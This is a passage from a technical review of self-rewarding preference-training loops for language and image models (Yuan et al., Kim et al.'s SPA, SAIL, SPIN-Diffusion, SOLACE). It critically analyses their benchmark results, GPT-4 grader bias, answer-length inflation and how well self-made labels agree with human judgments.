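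The gains varied by subject. On AlpacaEval, Yuan and colleagues found no improvement in mathematics or logical reasoning. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 grades out of 10, the average score for mathematics, code and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17 over the two rounds, while the average for the other subjects rose from 8.55 to 9.10. They conclude that the loop mainly helps the model use knowledge it already has, which fits the sharpening account. They also suspect that reasoning improved less because few of the seed prompts call for it.

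Several tests with fixed correct answers moved the other way.

| Test | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 57.5 | 54.5 | 53.1 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 35.5 | 33.1 | 31.9 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 85.0 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.4 |

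Yuan and colleagues describe these scores as roughly stable. Each drop is small, but four of the five scores fell in both rounds, as one would expect from slow forgetting. GPT-4's preference for the later models therefore does not mean that they had more knowledge.

The loop used two outside models. A fixed copy of Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta had trained on more than a million human preference annotations, wrote the new prompts but supplied no answers or labels. An appendix reports that the model in training can write the prompts instead. Claude 2 had a more important role because the researchers used its judgments to decide when to stop training. They saved the model every 200 steps and had Claude 2 compare its answers to 253 prompts with those from the previous save. This check could catch damage from DPO on self-made labels. The experiment therefore tested self-made labels combined with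 an outside stopping rule, and it does not show how well the loop would work without one.

One comparison in the study supports using preference pairs. When Yuan and colleagues added only the model's highest-graded answers as examples to imitate, performance did not improve, so the model seems to have needed the contrast with worse answers. The main experiment did not include a parallel run with labels from humans or a reward model, so it does not show how much better or worse those labels would have worked.

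### From 2,000 preference pairs to 60,000

*Spread Preference Annotation* (Kim and colleagues, ICLR 2025) uses a loop closer to the basic version, because its seed set consists of preference pairs. In the paper's first version, *Aligning Large Language Models with Self-generated Preference Data* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024), the method was called Selfee.

They began with a version of Mistral 7B that had been trained to follow instructions but not on preferences. The seed set was 2,000 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset with about 60,000 prompts (3.3% of the dataset). They kept only the prompts from the rest and used them in three rounds, in batches of 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000. By the end, the model had trained on 29 self-made pairs for every seed pair.

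The table shows the AlpacaEval 2 results after each stage. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's.

| Stage | Length-controlled win rate | Uncorrected win rate | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 7.58% | 4.72% | 901 |
| After the seed round | 9.03% | 7.68% | 1,802 |
| After round 1 | 11.88% | 12.95% | 2,150 |
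| After round 2 | 16.23% | 19.94% | 2,749 |
| After round 3 | 15.39% | 21.13% | 2,884 |

The loop improved the model more than the seed round had. But in round 3, the uncorrected win rate rose while the length-controlled rate fell by 0.84 points. With 805 prompts, chance can move a win rate of this size by about a point, so the length-controlled rate probably levelled off after round 2. In the first version of the paper, Kim and colleagues described the improvement as consistent across rounds, but in the published version they stop at two rounds for their newer models because they saw improvement only up to the second.

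Their most striking claim is that the loop did better with 3.3% of the UltraFeedback labels than training on all of them did. The loop reached a length-controlled win rate of 15.39%, compared with 11.75% for the same kind of starting model trained with DPO on the full set. But the full-data model trained on a fixed set of answers from other models, while the loop trained on fresh answers from the current model, which can be an advantage in itself. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) isolates the effect of where the answers came from by having one reward model label both the existing UltraFeedback answers and the model's fresh samples. Testing whether self-made labels beat a full set of outside labels would instead require applying both kinds of label to the same fresh samples.

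Kim and colleagues also tried to limit the damage from wrong labels. In each round, they identify the 10% of pairs on which the model is least confident and train on those with a softened loss:

L = −[ (1 − α) log p(y_w beats y_l) + α log p(y_l beats y_w) ]

Here p is the probability that the model being trained assigns to each outcome. With α = 0.1, the loss treats the label as 90% likely to be right. For the other pairs, α is zero, which gives the ordinary DPO loss.

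A model's confidence in its own labels is a weak check on them, so Kim and colleagues measure confidence with a hypothetical model that has moved further from the reference model in the same direction as the trained model. At each token, they take the trained model's raw scores for the possible next tokens and add a fraction λ of the difference between those scores and the reference model's. They set λ to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in the three rounds. This requires almost no extra computation because DPO already calculates both sets of scores.

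Without softening, the final length-controlled win rate was 14.41%. Softening raised it to 14.70%, and the extrapolated confidence measure raised it to 15.39%. Most of the gain therefore came from the basic loop. Softening also cannot reduce the effect of the most harmful errors, because a wrong label keeps its full weight when the model is confident about it.

### Whose preferences the seed set contains

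GPT-4 produced the UltraFeedback labels that Kim and colleagues describe as human preference data. Cui, Yuan and colleagues built the dataset to replace human annotators with a language model (*UltraFeedback*, 2023). They collected 63,967 instructions and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then scored all four answers together, from 1 to 5, for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a reason for each score. Cui and colleagues list the annotator as "AI" in a table of preference datasets, and Huang and colleagues also list GPT-4 as the source of the feedback.

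Developers turn these scores into preference pairs with a fixed rule, and no person compares the answers at any stage. In the common version that *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* describes, the answer with the highest overall score becomes the preferred one, and one of the other three, picked at random, becomes the rejected one. Kim and colleagues used a cleaned version of the dataset.

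The experiment can therefore show that a loop spreads a small number of GPT-4's preferences to many new prompts, but not that human preferences survive the process, because the seed contains them only indirectly. The tests have the same limitation, since GPT-4 also grades AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. If GPT-4 has preferences that people do not share, the model can learn them from the seed, the loop can strengthen them, and the benchmarks will score the result as an improvement.

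Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback alone and tested it on four datasets of human choices, which gives a rough measure of how closely GPT-4's preferences match human ones. The model picked the answer that people preferred in 66.8% of pairs on average, ranging from 65.1% to 68.4% across datasets. Adding public human data to the training set raised the average to 71.0%. GPT-4's labels may be closer to human opinion than the 66.8% figure suggests, because some of the errors reflect inconsistent human choices and some come from the reward model itself. Still, a loop that starts from GPT-4's labels may diverge from people on many of the pairs the reward model got wrong.

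For the seed set of Yuan and colleagues, volunteers wrote the answers that the first model imitates, and human rankings determined which grading examples entered the training data. Their main tests also used GPT-4, but it did not supply the seed labels. Their experiment is therefore better evidence about human seeds, although it involved one model and one run of the loop.

### Three labellers in the same loop

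To test their labelling rule, Kim and colleagues replaced it with each of two alternatives in turn and kept the rest of the loop the same. The first was PairRM, a public reward model that compares two answers. Its developers had trained it on roughly 500,000 pairs, including UltraFeedback itself. The second was a model as judge, a copy of the starting model fine-tuned on the seed pairs to name the better of two answers. None of the three runs used softened labels.

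| Labeller | Length-controlled win rate | Uncorrected win rate | Average answer length (characters) | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | 14.41% | 19.91% | 3,204 | 6.86 |
| PairRM | 11.87% | 9.46% | 1,292 | 6.98 |
| Model as judge | 9.28% | 9.18% | 1,711 | 6.67 |

The implicit reward beats PairRM by more than 10 points on the uncorrected win rate and by 2.5 on the length-controlled rate, but it falls slightly behind on MT-Bench. The first version's claim that it outperforms the alternatives on all metrics is therefore too strong. With softened labels, the loop scored 7.09 on MT-Bench, which is above PairRM's score, or 6.94 with the extrapolated confidence measure, which is just below it.

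A one-round test compares the labellers more cleanly because both start from the same model. Kim and colleagues ran the next round twice, starting from the round 1 model both times. The length-controlled win rate was 15.08% with implicit-reward labels and 13.57% with PairRM labels. They suggest that PairRM does worse because the model's answers differ from those PairRM was trained on, whereas the implicit reward comes from the model that wrote the answers. They also found that the choice of reference model for the implicit reward affected the results.

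Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 both labelled the seed pairs and graded the final answers. The implicit reward had learned only from GPT-4's labels, while a large part of PairRM's training data consisted of human choices between summaries and between chatbot answers. A labeller that shares GPT-4's preferences has an advantage on a benchmark graded by GPT-4, even if people would find the two labellers equally good. Still, the experiment shows that a seed of 2,000 pairs can yield labels about as useful for this benchmark as those of a reward model trained on 250 times as many.

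Using the model as a judge barely improved on the seed-trained model's length-controlled win rate of 9.03%, possibly because the judge stayed fixed while the model being trained changed. Kim and colleagues therefore retrained the judge from the round 1 model before round 2, but the win rate rose only from 9.49% to 9.74%.

Yuan and colleagues had much more success with a judge, but their model had ten times as many parameters. Their judge also justified its scores in writing, while the judge in the Mistral experiment only chose whichever of the letters A and B was more probable. The results could differ because only large models make good judges, or because the methods were different.

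### No preference pairs, and other models

Kim and colleagues also ran the loop without any seed preference pairs. They started from Mistral-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions, and used the pre-trained base model as the reference. The implicit reward then measures how much more probable instruction tuning made an answer. Over three rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose from 10.14% to 11.59%, and the MT-Bench score from 6.78 to 7.12.

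They take this as a sign that the model can use what it learned about human preferences in earlier training. The run has no preference pairs, but instruction tuning takes the place of a seed set, because examples of good answers also make some outputs more probable than others. This fits the mathematical prediction that the implicit reward amplifies whatever the previous training stage favoured. The gain of 1.45 points is much smaller than the 6.36 points that the main loop added after its seed round, but the starting models differ, so the gap is only weak evidence for the value of preference labels.

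The loop also improved Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, by less. The seed round raised its length-controlled win rate from 5.88% to 7.02%, and one round of self-annotation raised it to 9.10%. Kim and colleagues saw no clear improvement in later rounds and report only the first. They attribute this to the model's size. A weaker model may produce fewer good answers to reinforce or label answers less accurately, and win rates alone don't show which.

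The published version adds experiments with Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 14B. For these models, Kim and colleagues raised the learning rate, lowered β from 0.1 to 0.01 and limited the loop to two rounds. The method therefore needs some adjustment for each model, and developers who tune these settings against a benchmark are using outside judgments that aren't included in the count of seed labels.

In 2026, He and colleagues adapted the approach to image models. The theory in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* assumes a different labelling rule from the ones Yuan and colleagues and Kim and colleagues used, so their results neither confirm nor refute the theory.

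### A reward model that labels existing answers

Huang and colleagues had a reward model repeatedly label pairs of fixed answers and train on its own labels. They trained a language model only at the end, using reinforcement learning guided by the finished reward model. This design cannot show what happens when a model trains on its own writing, but it lets researchers check the reward model's labels directly, because someone has already labelled every pair.

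The reward model first trains on 15% of the available labelled pairs. It then gives every remaining answer a score between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the answer is good. A filter decides which pairs enter the next training set:

1. If enough pairs have one answer above 0.55 and the other below 0.45, the filter keeps those pairs. On one dataset, 600 was enough.
2. If too few pairs qualify, it keeps those whose two scores differ by more than 0.3, even if both answers look good or both look bad.
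3. If too few pairs meet that condition as well, the loop stops.

The filter thus first selects pairs in which one answer seems good and the other bad, and later selects pairs with subtler differences. The first thresholds, 0.55 and 0.45, are lenient because both are close to chance (0.5). Huang and colleagues also tried stricter thresholds and kept the values that gave the most consistent improvement.

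The table gives the accuracy of a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, meaning the percentage of held-out pairs in which it scored the preferred answer higher.

| Dataset | Who supplied the labels | After the seed | After the loop | With all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness part (chatbot answers) | People | 56.9 | 68.6 | 70.5 |
| Summarize (summaries) | People | 58.0 | 68.4 | 68.6 |
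| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| Stack Overflow (programming answers) | Users' votes | 69.0 | 70.8 | 69.0 |

Across these datasets and three base models, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points. The final average was 0.3 points below that of reward models trained on all the labels, though accuracy was higher than theirs in five of the twelve combinations of dataset and model. The first pass usually raised accuracy the most. The second raised it the least and slightly lowered it for one model, but switching to finer distinctions then raised it further. Two of the datasets contain direct human comparisons, so this is the best of the three experiments for checking whether labels still match human preferences after the loop.

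Huang and colleagues used more than 15% of the human labels, though. Before reward modelling, they trained each base model to imitate the preferred answers from 30% of the dataset, which also uses the human choices. They reserved another 65% for the reward model, and the seed was 15% of that part. Together, the two stages used labels from about 40% of the dataset, compared with 95% for the full-data version. On the helpfulness data, which has about 118,000 examples, the seed alone is roughly 11,500 pairs, several times as many as Kim and colleagues used.

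The seed models' low scores suggest that they may have been undertrained, in which case some of the gain may have come from additional training steps. After training on those 11,500 pairs, the reward model built on Llama 2 13B reached only 59.5% on the helpfulness data. Cui and colleagues report 66.7% on human helpfulness judgments from the same source for a reward model of the same size trained only on UltraFeedback. Training a model on the seed pairs for as many steps as the loop would test this explanation, but the main comparison does not include one. On Stack Overflow, the seed-trained Llama 3 8B already matched the version trained on all the labels, so similar scores after the loop are weak evidence about whether self-made labels can replace human ones.

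Huang and colleagues also offer a proof that accuracy never falls from one pass to the next. They assume that confident labels are right more than half the time, which is not enough to guarantee this. A model that is right on 70% of pairs could easily get worse if it trains on labels that are right on only 55%. The measured gains suggest that the actual labels were more accurate than the assumed minimum.

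In the final stage, Huang and colleagues used the reward models to train language models, then used GPT-4o to compare their answers. On the helpfulness data, models trained with the self-labelled reward models beat models trained only to imitate preferred answers and did about as well as models trained with the full-data reward models. They did not feed the improved models' answers back into the loop because it would have taken too much computing.

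### Longer answers

In both experiments that trained on the model's own samples, answers grew much longer. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the average length rose from 1,092 characters to 1,552 and then 2,552, while the win rate roughly doubled. GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, so length may explain part of the higher win rate. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but their results are not corrected for length because they released them three months before AlpacaEval's developers introduced the length correction in April 2024. Their own blind comparisons do not remove the problem, because people can also favour longer answers, and length may have revealed which model wrote an answer.

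In the Mistral experiment, the uncorrected win rate rose by 13.5 points from the seed round to the end of round 3, while the length-controlled rate rose by 6.4. Less than half of the apparent gain remains after the correction, but the improvement is still substantial. The correction estimates how length affects GPT-4's verdicts, not whether people wanted the extra text. Features that tend to come with length, such as lists and added detail, may still affect the result.

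The seed round doubled the average answer from 901 to 1,802 characters before the model had labelled any data itself, and the loop then added another 60%. In the run without preference pairs, three rounds increased the length by only 36%. This suggests that the loop amplified a tendency that the seed round had introduced. The longer answers may faithfully extend GPT-4's preferences in the seed labels, reflect an error that grew over the rounds, or both. Kim and colleagues could have distinguished these explanations by comparing, after each round, how often the labeller chose the longer answer in held-out UltraFeedback pairs with how often GPT-4 had.

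Kim and colleagues tried to limit length in two ways. They capped sampled answers at 300 tokens, which they put at about 900 characters, yet the final model's answers on the benchmark were three times as long. The cap may have contributed to the problem, because the model can't learn when to finish from answers that were cut off. Separately, they subtracted a length penalty from the implicit reward, much as Chen and colleagues did. This reduced the average length after two rounds from 2,749 to 2,448 characters, but it also lowered the length-controlled win rate from 16.23% to 14.46%. The answers were still much longer than after the seed round.

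An example in the paper shows how extra detail can mislead. Asked who Larry Page is, the model before preference training correctly wrote that he graduated from the University of Michigan. The seed-trained model left out his education and credited him with a Presidential Medal of Freedom, which he never received. After the loop, the answer was several times longer. It repeated the medal claim and falsely added that he earned his bachelor's degree at Stanford, ran Google without a break until 2019 and was named Time's Person of the Year. Kim and colleagues present this answer as more detailed and informative. One example cannot show how often this happens, and the win rates do not measure factual accuracy separately. In the experiment of Yuan and colleagues, however, the score on factual questions fell as the answers grew longer.

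## Image model experiments that start from a small seed set

In the Mistral experiment by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4 labelled the seed pairs. Most of the image experiments use Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices made by people. SAIL, the loop developed by He and colleagues, starts from a small part of that dataset, so it tests whether a loop can extend human judgments better than the Mistral experiment does. However, its evaluation is weak because it relies on automatic scorers.

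### How a diffusion model judges images

A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise added to its training pictures. To make a picture, it starts from pure noise and, guided by the prompt, removes a little of the predicted noise at each step until a clear image remains.

The exact probability of a finished image is out of reach, because computing it would mean adding up every sequence of denoising steps that could lead to that image. He and colleagues use the error in predicting added noise instead. The noise prediction defines a bell-shaped distribution over possible clean images, and an image's log-probability under that distribution falls as the squared error rises. The log-ratio in the implicit reward therefore becomes a difference between two errors:

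r(x, y) ≈ (β/2) × ( ‖ε − ε_ref(y_t, x, t)‖² − ‖ε − ε_θ(y_t, x, t)‖² )

Here x is the prompt, y is the image, ε is the added noise and y_t is the image after adding noise at level t. ε_θ and ε_ref are the noise predictions of the trained model and the reference model, and ‖·‖² is the squared error. The reward is positive if preference training has made the model better at predicting the noise on this image. One draw of t and ε gives an unreliable reward, so the method averages over ten random draws.

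The example below uses invented errors, averaged over the draws, and β = 5,000, the value they used in training.

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model's error | 0.1200 | 0.0900 |
| Trained model's error | 0.1196 | 0.0899 |
| Improvement | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |
| Implicit reward (2,500 × improvement) | 1.00 | 0.25 |

A becomes the preferred image, with a Bradley–Terry probability of σ(0.75), or about 0.68. The trained model still predicts the noise on B more accurately, but preference training improved its predictions more on A than on B.

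The paper uses the same symbol for the model before and after the seed round, so it is unclear which one is the reference for labelling. It is presumably the earlier model, because using the seed-trained model would make every reward in round 1 zero.

### How SAIL works

The seed set is 50,000 of the 851,293 usable pairs, or about 6%. He et al. first train a model on it with Diffusion-DPO, the standard adaptation of DPO to diffusion models. In each round, they then pair the best and worst of eight images per prompt and train the next model on these pairs mixed with human pairs from the seed set.

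SAIL ran three rounds on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 10,000, 20,000 and 20,000 prompts, and two on SDXL, a larger model. At one pair per prompt, the Stable Diffusion 1.5 run produced about 50,000 self-made pairs, or one for every seed pair. That is a much lower ratio than in the Mistral loop, which produced 29 for every seed pair from a seed set one twenty-fifth the size.

The rounds may also reuse prompts from the seed set. Pick-a-Pic has 58,960 distinct prompts, so the three rounds could use 50,000 new ones only if the seed pairs covered fewer than 9,000. A random draw of 50,000 pairs would probably cover more than that.

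Pairing the best and worst of eight images raised scores more than pairing two randomly chosen images. After one round on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the score from ImageReward, an automatic scorer, rose from 0.072 to 0.114 with best-and-worst pairs and to 0.106 with random pairs. On HPSv2, another automatic scorer, the gains were 0.11 points with best-and-worst pairs and 0.02 with random pairs.

### Scores by round

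The table gives average scores on 500 Pick-a-Pic validation prompts. PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 are models trained on human choices between images. The aesthetics scorer rates visual appeal without using the prompt.

| Model and stage | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetics | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable Diffusion 1.5** | 20.62 | −0.013 | 5.38 | 26.21 |
| After the seed round | 20.80 | 0.072 | 5.42 | 26.38 |
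| After round 1 | 20.89 | 0.114 | 5.46 | 26.49 |
| After round 2 | 20.95 | 0.173 | 5.47 | 26.65 |
| After round 3 | 21.00 | 0.233 | 5.49 | 26.75 |
| Diffusion-DPO on all pairs | 21.07 | 0.206 | 5.48 | 26.57 |
| **SDXL** | 22.13 | 0.689 | 6.04 | 26.80 |
| After the seed round | 22.40 | 0.871 | 6.04 | 27.08 |
| After round 1 | 22.53 | 0.936 | 6.08 | 27.21 |
| After round 2 | 22.51 | 0.984 | 6.16 | 27.32 |
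| Diffusion-DPO on all pairs | 22.59 | 0.934 | 6.02 | 27.27 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the loop raised every score more than the seed round did. On SDXL, the seed round accounted for more than half of the total gain in PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2, and PickScore fell slightly in the last round.

SAIL scores higher than Diffusion-DPO on ImageReward, aesthetics and HPSv2 for both models, but slightly lower on PickScore. Under the Bradley–Terry rule used to train PickScore, a gap of 0.07 points corresponds to a preference of about 52% to 48%. SAIL's total PickScore gain of 0.38 points on Stable Diffusion 1.5 corresponds to about 59% to 41%.

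The results are similar on the HPSv2 benchmark, which has 3,200 prompts in four styles. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SAIL beats Diffusion-DPO in all four styles. On SDXL, it wins in three and trails slightly on paintings (27.78 against 27.82).

On PartiPrompts, a more varied set of 1,632 prompts, PickScore fell from 21.62 to 21.61 and ImageReward from 0.320 to 0.307 in the last round reported for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The other two scores, aesthetics and HPSv2, rose. The drops are too small to establish a decline, but they also give no evidence that every measure was still improving.

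### What the scorers measure

He et al. conclude that a diffusion model's self-improvement can "effectively replace both large-scale human annotation and external reward models". This claim is about human preferences, but the main paper reports no human ratings of the images and no error bars.

How informative the scores are depends on how well the scorers match people's choices. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, tested this on pairs for 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts by counting how often each scorer gave the higher score to the image people chose. (They are a different group from the Yuan and colleagues who trained Llama 2 to grade its own answers.) PickScore agreed with people on 74.1% of pairs, ImageReward on 62.0% and HPS on 61.5%. The aesthetics scorer agreed on 51.9%, which is indistinguishable from guessing in a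 sample of this size.

SAIL therefore leads on three scorers that match these human choices less often and trails on the one that matches them best. PickScore has an advantage in this test because its developers trained it on Pick-a-Pic. A scorer that is right on only 62% of pairs can still rank two models correctly over hundreds of prompts if its mistakes are random, but averaging does not remove a consistent bias, such as favouring saturated colours.

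PickScore is also the closest these results come to a check for drift, because it reflects choices from Pick-a-Pic, the source of the seed set. It rose in every round on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and fell by 0.02 at the end on SDXL, so there is no sign of large drift.

The comparison with Diffusion-DPO also depends on how well the Diffusion-DPO model was trained. Yuan and colleagues tested the published version, based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and one they trained themselves. The published version had a PickScore of 21.59, and theirs had 21.89. This 0.30 difference is several times SAIL's deficit, and a similar change in the baseline could easily reverse some of SAIL's small leads.

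### SAIL against reward models and more human labels

In one test, He and colleagues compared two labelling methods. They started from the seed-trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and ran a single round with either the model's own labels or labels from the aesthetics scorer.

| Stage | ImageReward | Aesthetics | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the seed round | 0.072 | 5.42 | 26.38 |
| One round with self-made labels | 0.114 | 5.46 | 26.49 |
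| One round with aesthetics labels | 0.094 | 5.53 | 26.35 |

Training on the aesthetics scorer's labels raised the aesthetics score more than training on self-made labels did, but it slightly lowered HPSv2. The self-made labels improved all three scores. The paper takes this as evidence that it is hard to improve every aspect of an image with a single reward model. However, the aesthetics scorer ignores the prompt and barely beats chance at predicting people's choices in Pick-a-Pic. The result is therefore little evidence about how self-made labels compare with labels from stronger reward models, such as PickScore or ImageReward, which would have been a harder test.

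The main SAIL results include a comparison with SPO, which uses Pick-a-Pic to train a reward model that judges intermediate denoising steps. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SPO scores higher than the final SAIL model on PickScore (21.20 against 21.00) and aesthetics (5.68 against 5.49), the same on HPSv2, and lower on ImageReward (0.158 against 0.233). It also leads in three of the four styles on the HPSv2 benchmark. SPO differs from SAIL in both its training method and its use of human data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels, but it does show that SAIL had not made reward models redundant.

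Another experiment started from a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had already trained on all the Pick-a-Pic pairs. Two rounds of the loop, with prompts from another collection, raised PickScore from 21.07 to 21.27 and ImageReward from 0.206 to 0.430, compared with 20.95 and 0.173 for the small-seed version after two rounds. Self-made labels can therefore improve a model's scores even after it has trained on the full human dataset. The higher final scores suggest that the other 94% of the human pairs were still useful, although the different prompts may account for part of the gap.

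### When the human-chosen image always wins

SPIN-Diffusion, a method by Yuan and colleagues, pairs an image that people chose in Pick-a-Pic with a new image that the current model generates for the same prompt. The human-chosen image is always the preferred one, so the model doesn't have to judge images and risk labeling them wrongly. Training uses a loss of the same form as DPO, with the model from the previous round as the reference, and the next round replaces the rejected images with new samples.

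The human-chosen images give SPIN-Diffusion's training loop a fixed target. If the model's output matched their distribution, the two images in each pair would be indistinguishable on average and training would have nothing left to correct. SAIL has no such stopping point. However, SPIN-Diffusion needs a human-chosen image for every training prompt, so it cannot extend a small seed set to new prompts. It also labels the human-chosen image as better than the model's own without anyone having compared them, an assumption that becomes less reliable as the model improves.

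Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained for three rounds and tested on 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts. Five images were generated for each prompt, and the one with the highest average score was kept. This selection raises the scores, so they are not comparable with SAIL's. Even the untrained model scores 0.816 on ImageReward with this method, compared with −0.013 in SAIL's evaluation.

| Model | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetics | HPS |
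|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 21.20 | 0.816 | 5.77 | 0.2699 |
| Trained to imitate the chosen images | 21.45 | 1.105 | 5.95 | 0.2749 |
| Diffusion-DPO, their own version | 21.89 | 1.050 | 5.89 | 0.2753 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 1 | 21.67 | 1.013 | 6.12 | 0.2728 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 2 | 21.96 | 1.109 | 6.24 | 0.2751 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 3 | 22.00 | 1.124 | 6.25 | 0.2759 |

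The final model beats Diffusion-DPO on all four scorers without using the images people rejected. Its largest advantage is on aesthetics, the least informative scorer, where it wins 86.8% of prompt-by-prompt comparisons. It wins 62.4% on PickScore and about 56% on the other two. The Pick-a-Pic images came from SDXL-beta and Dreamlike, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, so some of the improvement may come from imitating better models rather than learning what people prefer.

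The study tested the value of fresh samples by comparing two ways to continue training after round 1. PickScore and HPS got worse when the researchers extended round 1, still using the original model's images as the rejected examples. Both scores improved when they moved to round 2, which used new images from the updated model. Round 3 brought only a small gain, but the researchers had cut the learning rate for that round to 1/400 of its earlier value, so the result does not show that the method had reached its limit.

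*Improvement-Guided Iterative DPO for Diffusion Models* uses human preference pairs to train a separate model to improve images. This model then produces an improved version of each new image from the current diffusion model. The improved version becomes the preferred image and the original becomes the rejected one. Training can therefore continue for repeated rounds without new human labels, but the results depend on whether the separate model's changes are real improvements.

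### Improvement without preference labels

Better scores do not always mean that a model has learned more about human preferences. *Self-NPO* (2025) improves images without any preference labels by using a deliberately weakened copy of the model. The method builds on classifier-free guidance, a standard technique in which the model makes two noise predictions at each step and exaggerates the difference between them:

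ε_guided = (ω + 1) ε_pos − ω ε_neg

ε_pos is the prediction for the user's prompt, ε_neg is a prediction for an empty or unwanted prompt, and ω sets the strength. Self-NPO trains a copy of the model on partly generated images from the model itself, which makes the copy slightly worse, and then uses the copy for ε_neg. The guidance steers each image away from the copy's typical faults, such as blur and broken structure. The copy must stay similar to the original, because subtracting unrelated predictions would greatly increase the noise. With ω = 5, two independent predictions would give 61 times the normal variance.

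On SDXL, Self-NPO, which uses no preference labels, raised PickScore from 22.06 to 22.26 and ImageReward from 0.625 to 0.670. An earlier version of the method, which learns what to avoid from reversed preference labels, reached 22.25 and 0.683. The labels made a clearer difference on HPSv2.1, which rose by 0.94 points with them and 0.20 without. In SAIL's SDXL experiment, the two self-labelled rounds added 0.11 to both PickScore and ImageReward. The set-ups differ, but a PickScore gain of that size can evidently come from removing common image faults, without any new information about preferences.

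Self-NPO exploits the known tendency of image models trained on their own outputs to compound their errors and amplify biases, which Alemohammad and colleagues (2025) explain. *Neon* (Alemohammad and colleagues, 2026) also uses self-training to improve a model, by extrapolating away from its effect. With 0.36% extra training compute, the method set a record on ImageNet, a standard image collection, for how closely the statistics of generated images match those of real ones, a measure that does not involve human preferences. *Self-NPO* also applies its method to CogVideoX, a video model, and He and colleagues suggest video as a future use for SAIL because preference data is harder to collect for video.

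In *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, Kim and Cho (2026) train a model on its own judgments without a human seed set. Like SAIL, their method, SOLACE, adds noise to a finished image and measures the prediction error. SOLACE rewards a low error, whereas SAIL rewards an improvement over a reference model, so SOLACE would give image B the higher reward in the numerical example above. Its reward is the image counterpart of the log-probability rule, which strengthens outputs to which the model already assigns high probability. Reinforcement learning then makes the higher-scoring images in each group of 16 more probable.

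The model sometimes began producing blank or textureless images, on which added noise is very easy to predict. This is the kind of failure one would expect from self-confirmation. Kim and Cho prevented it by training on only the last 60% of the denoising steps and generating the training images with classifier-free guidance.

SOLACE improved a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 mainly on tasks with checkable answers. Its score for placing the right objects in the right arrangement rose from 0.65 to 0.71, and its score for rendering text rose from 0.61 to 0.67. Among the preference scores, PickScore rose only from 22.34 to 22.41, and HPSv2.1 fell slightly. In a study with 40 participants and about 3,600 responses, people favoured the trained model over the original for both visual appeal and match to the prompt. SAIL's main results lack such direct human evidence, but Kim and Cho acknowledge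 that self-confidence does not align strongly with human preference.

The SOLACE paper also applies its self-made reward to a model already trained with rewards from PickScore, a scorer of human preferences. The model's PickScore fell from 23.50 to 22.73, so it lost about two thirds of its earlier gain, while its object-arrangement score rose from 0.54 to 0.77. The paper describes the loss on the targeted reward as mild. That is fair for the models first trained on object arrangement or text, which lost about a tenth of their gains, but not for the PickScore model, although some of its original 23.50 may have come from exploiting the scorer's flaws.

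## How well self-made labels agree with people

A trained model's benchmark score depends on its labels, its training settings and the grader's taste, so agreement studies test the labels separately.

### A judge tested on its seed source

Yuan and colleagues had a Llama 2 model grade its own answers, and tested its judgment on 541 held-out examples that people had ranked. These examples come from Open Assistant, as does the seed set, and each prompt has 2.85 ranked answers on average. The first column of results is for a model trained only to imitate human-written answers, with no grading examples.

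| Measure | Without grading examples | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the same order as the human ranking | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Prompts with the whole order right | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Answers scored 5 out of 5 that people ranked highest | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Rank correlation (Kendall's τ) | 0.233 | 0.253 | 0.315 | 0.324 |

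Training on the 1,630 grading examples, which the researchers had filtered against human rankings, raised pairwise accuracy by 13.6 points before self-training began, and two rounds of self-training added 3.0. If the 541 test examples are single graded answers, like the training examples, they cover about 190 prompts and some 500 pairs, so an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of almost two points. The comparison between models is more precise than that because they all ranked the same pairs, but a rise of 3.0 points is still weak evidence of better judgment.

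The judge was also less decisive than the pairwise figure suggests. Without ties, ordering 78.7% of pairs correctly would give a Kendall's τ of about 0.57, more than twice the reported value. Random guessing without ties would get the whole order right on more than 20% of prompts, which is more often than the judge did. The judge must therefore have given many answers equal scores, and the pairwise accuracy probably leaves ties out or treats them leniently. Ties matter less for the loop, which discards tied pairs, but they reduce the amount of training data. When Yuan and colleagues ran the loop without the grading examples, the scores tended to converge on 4 out of 5, and the first round produced 541 usable pairs instead of 3,964.

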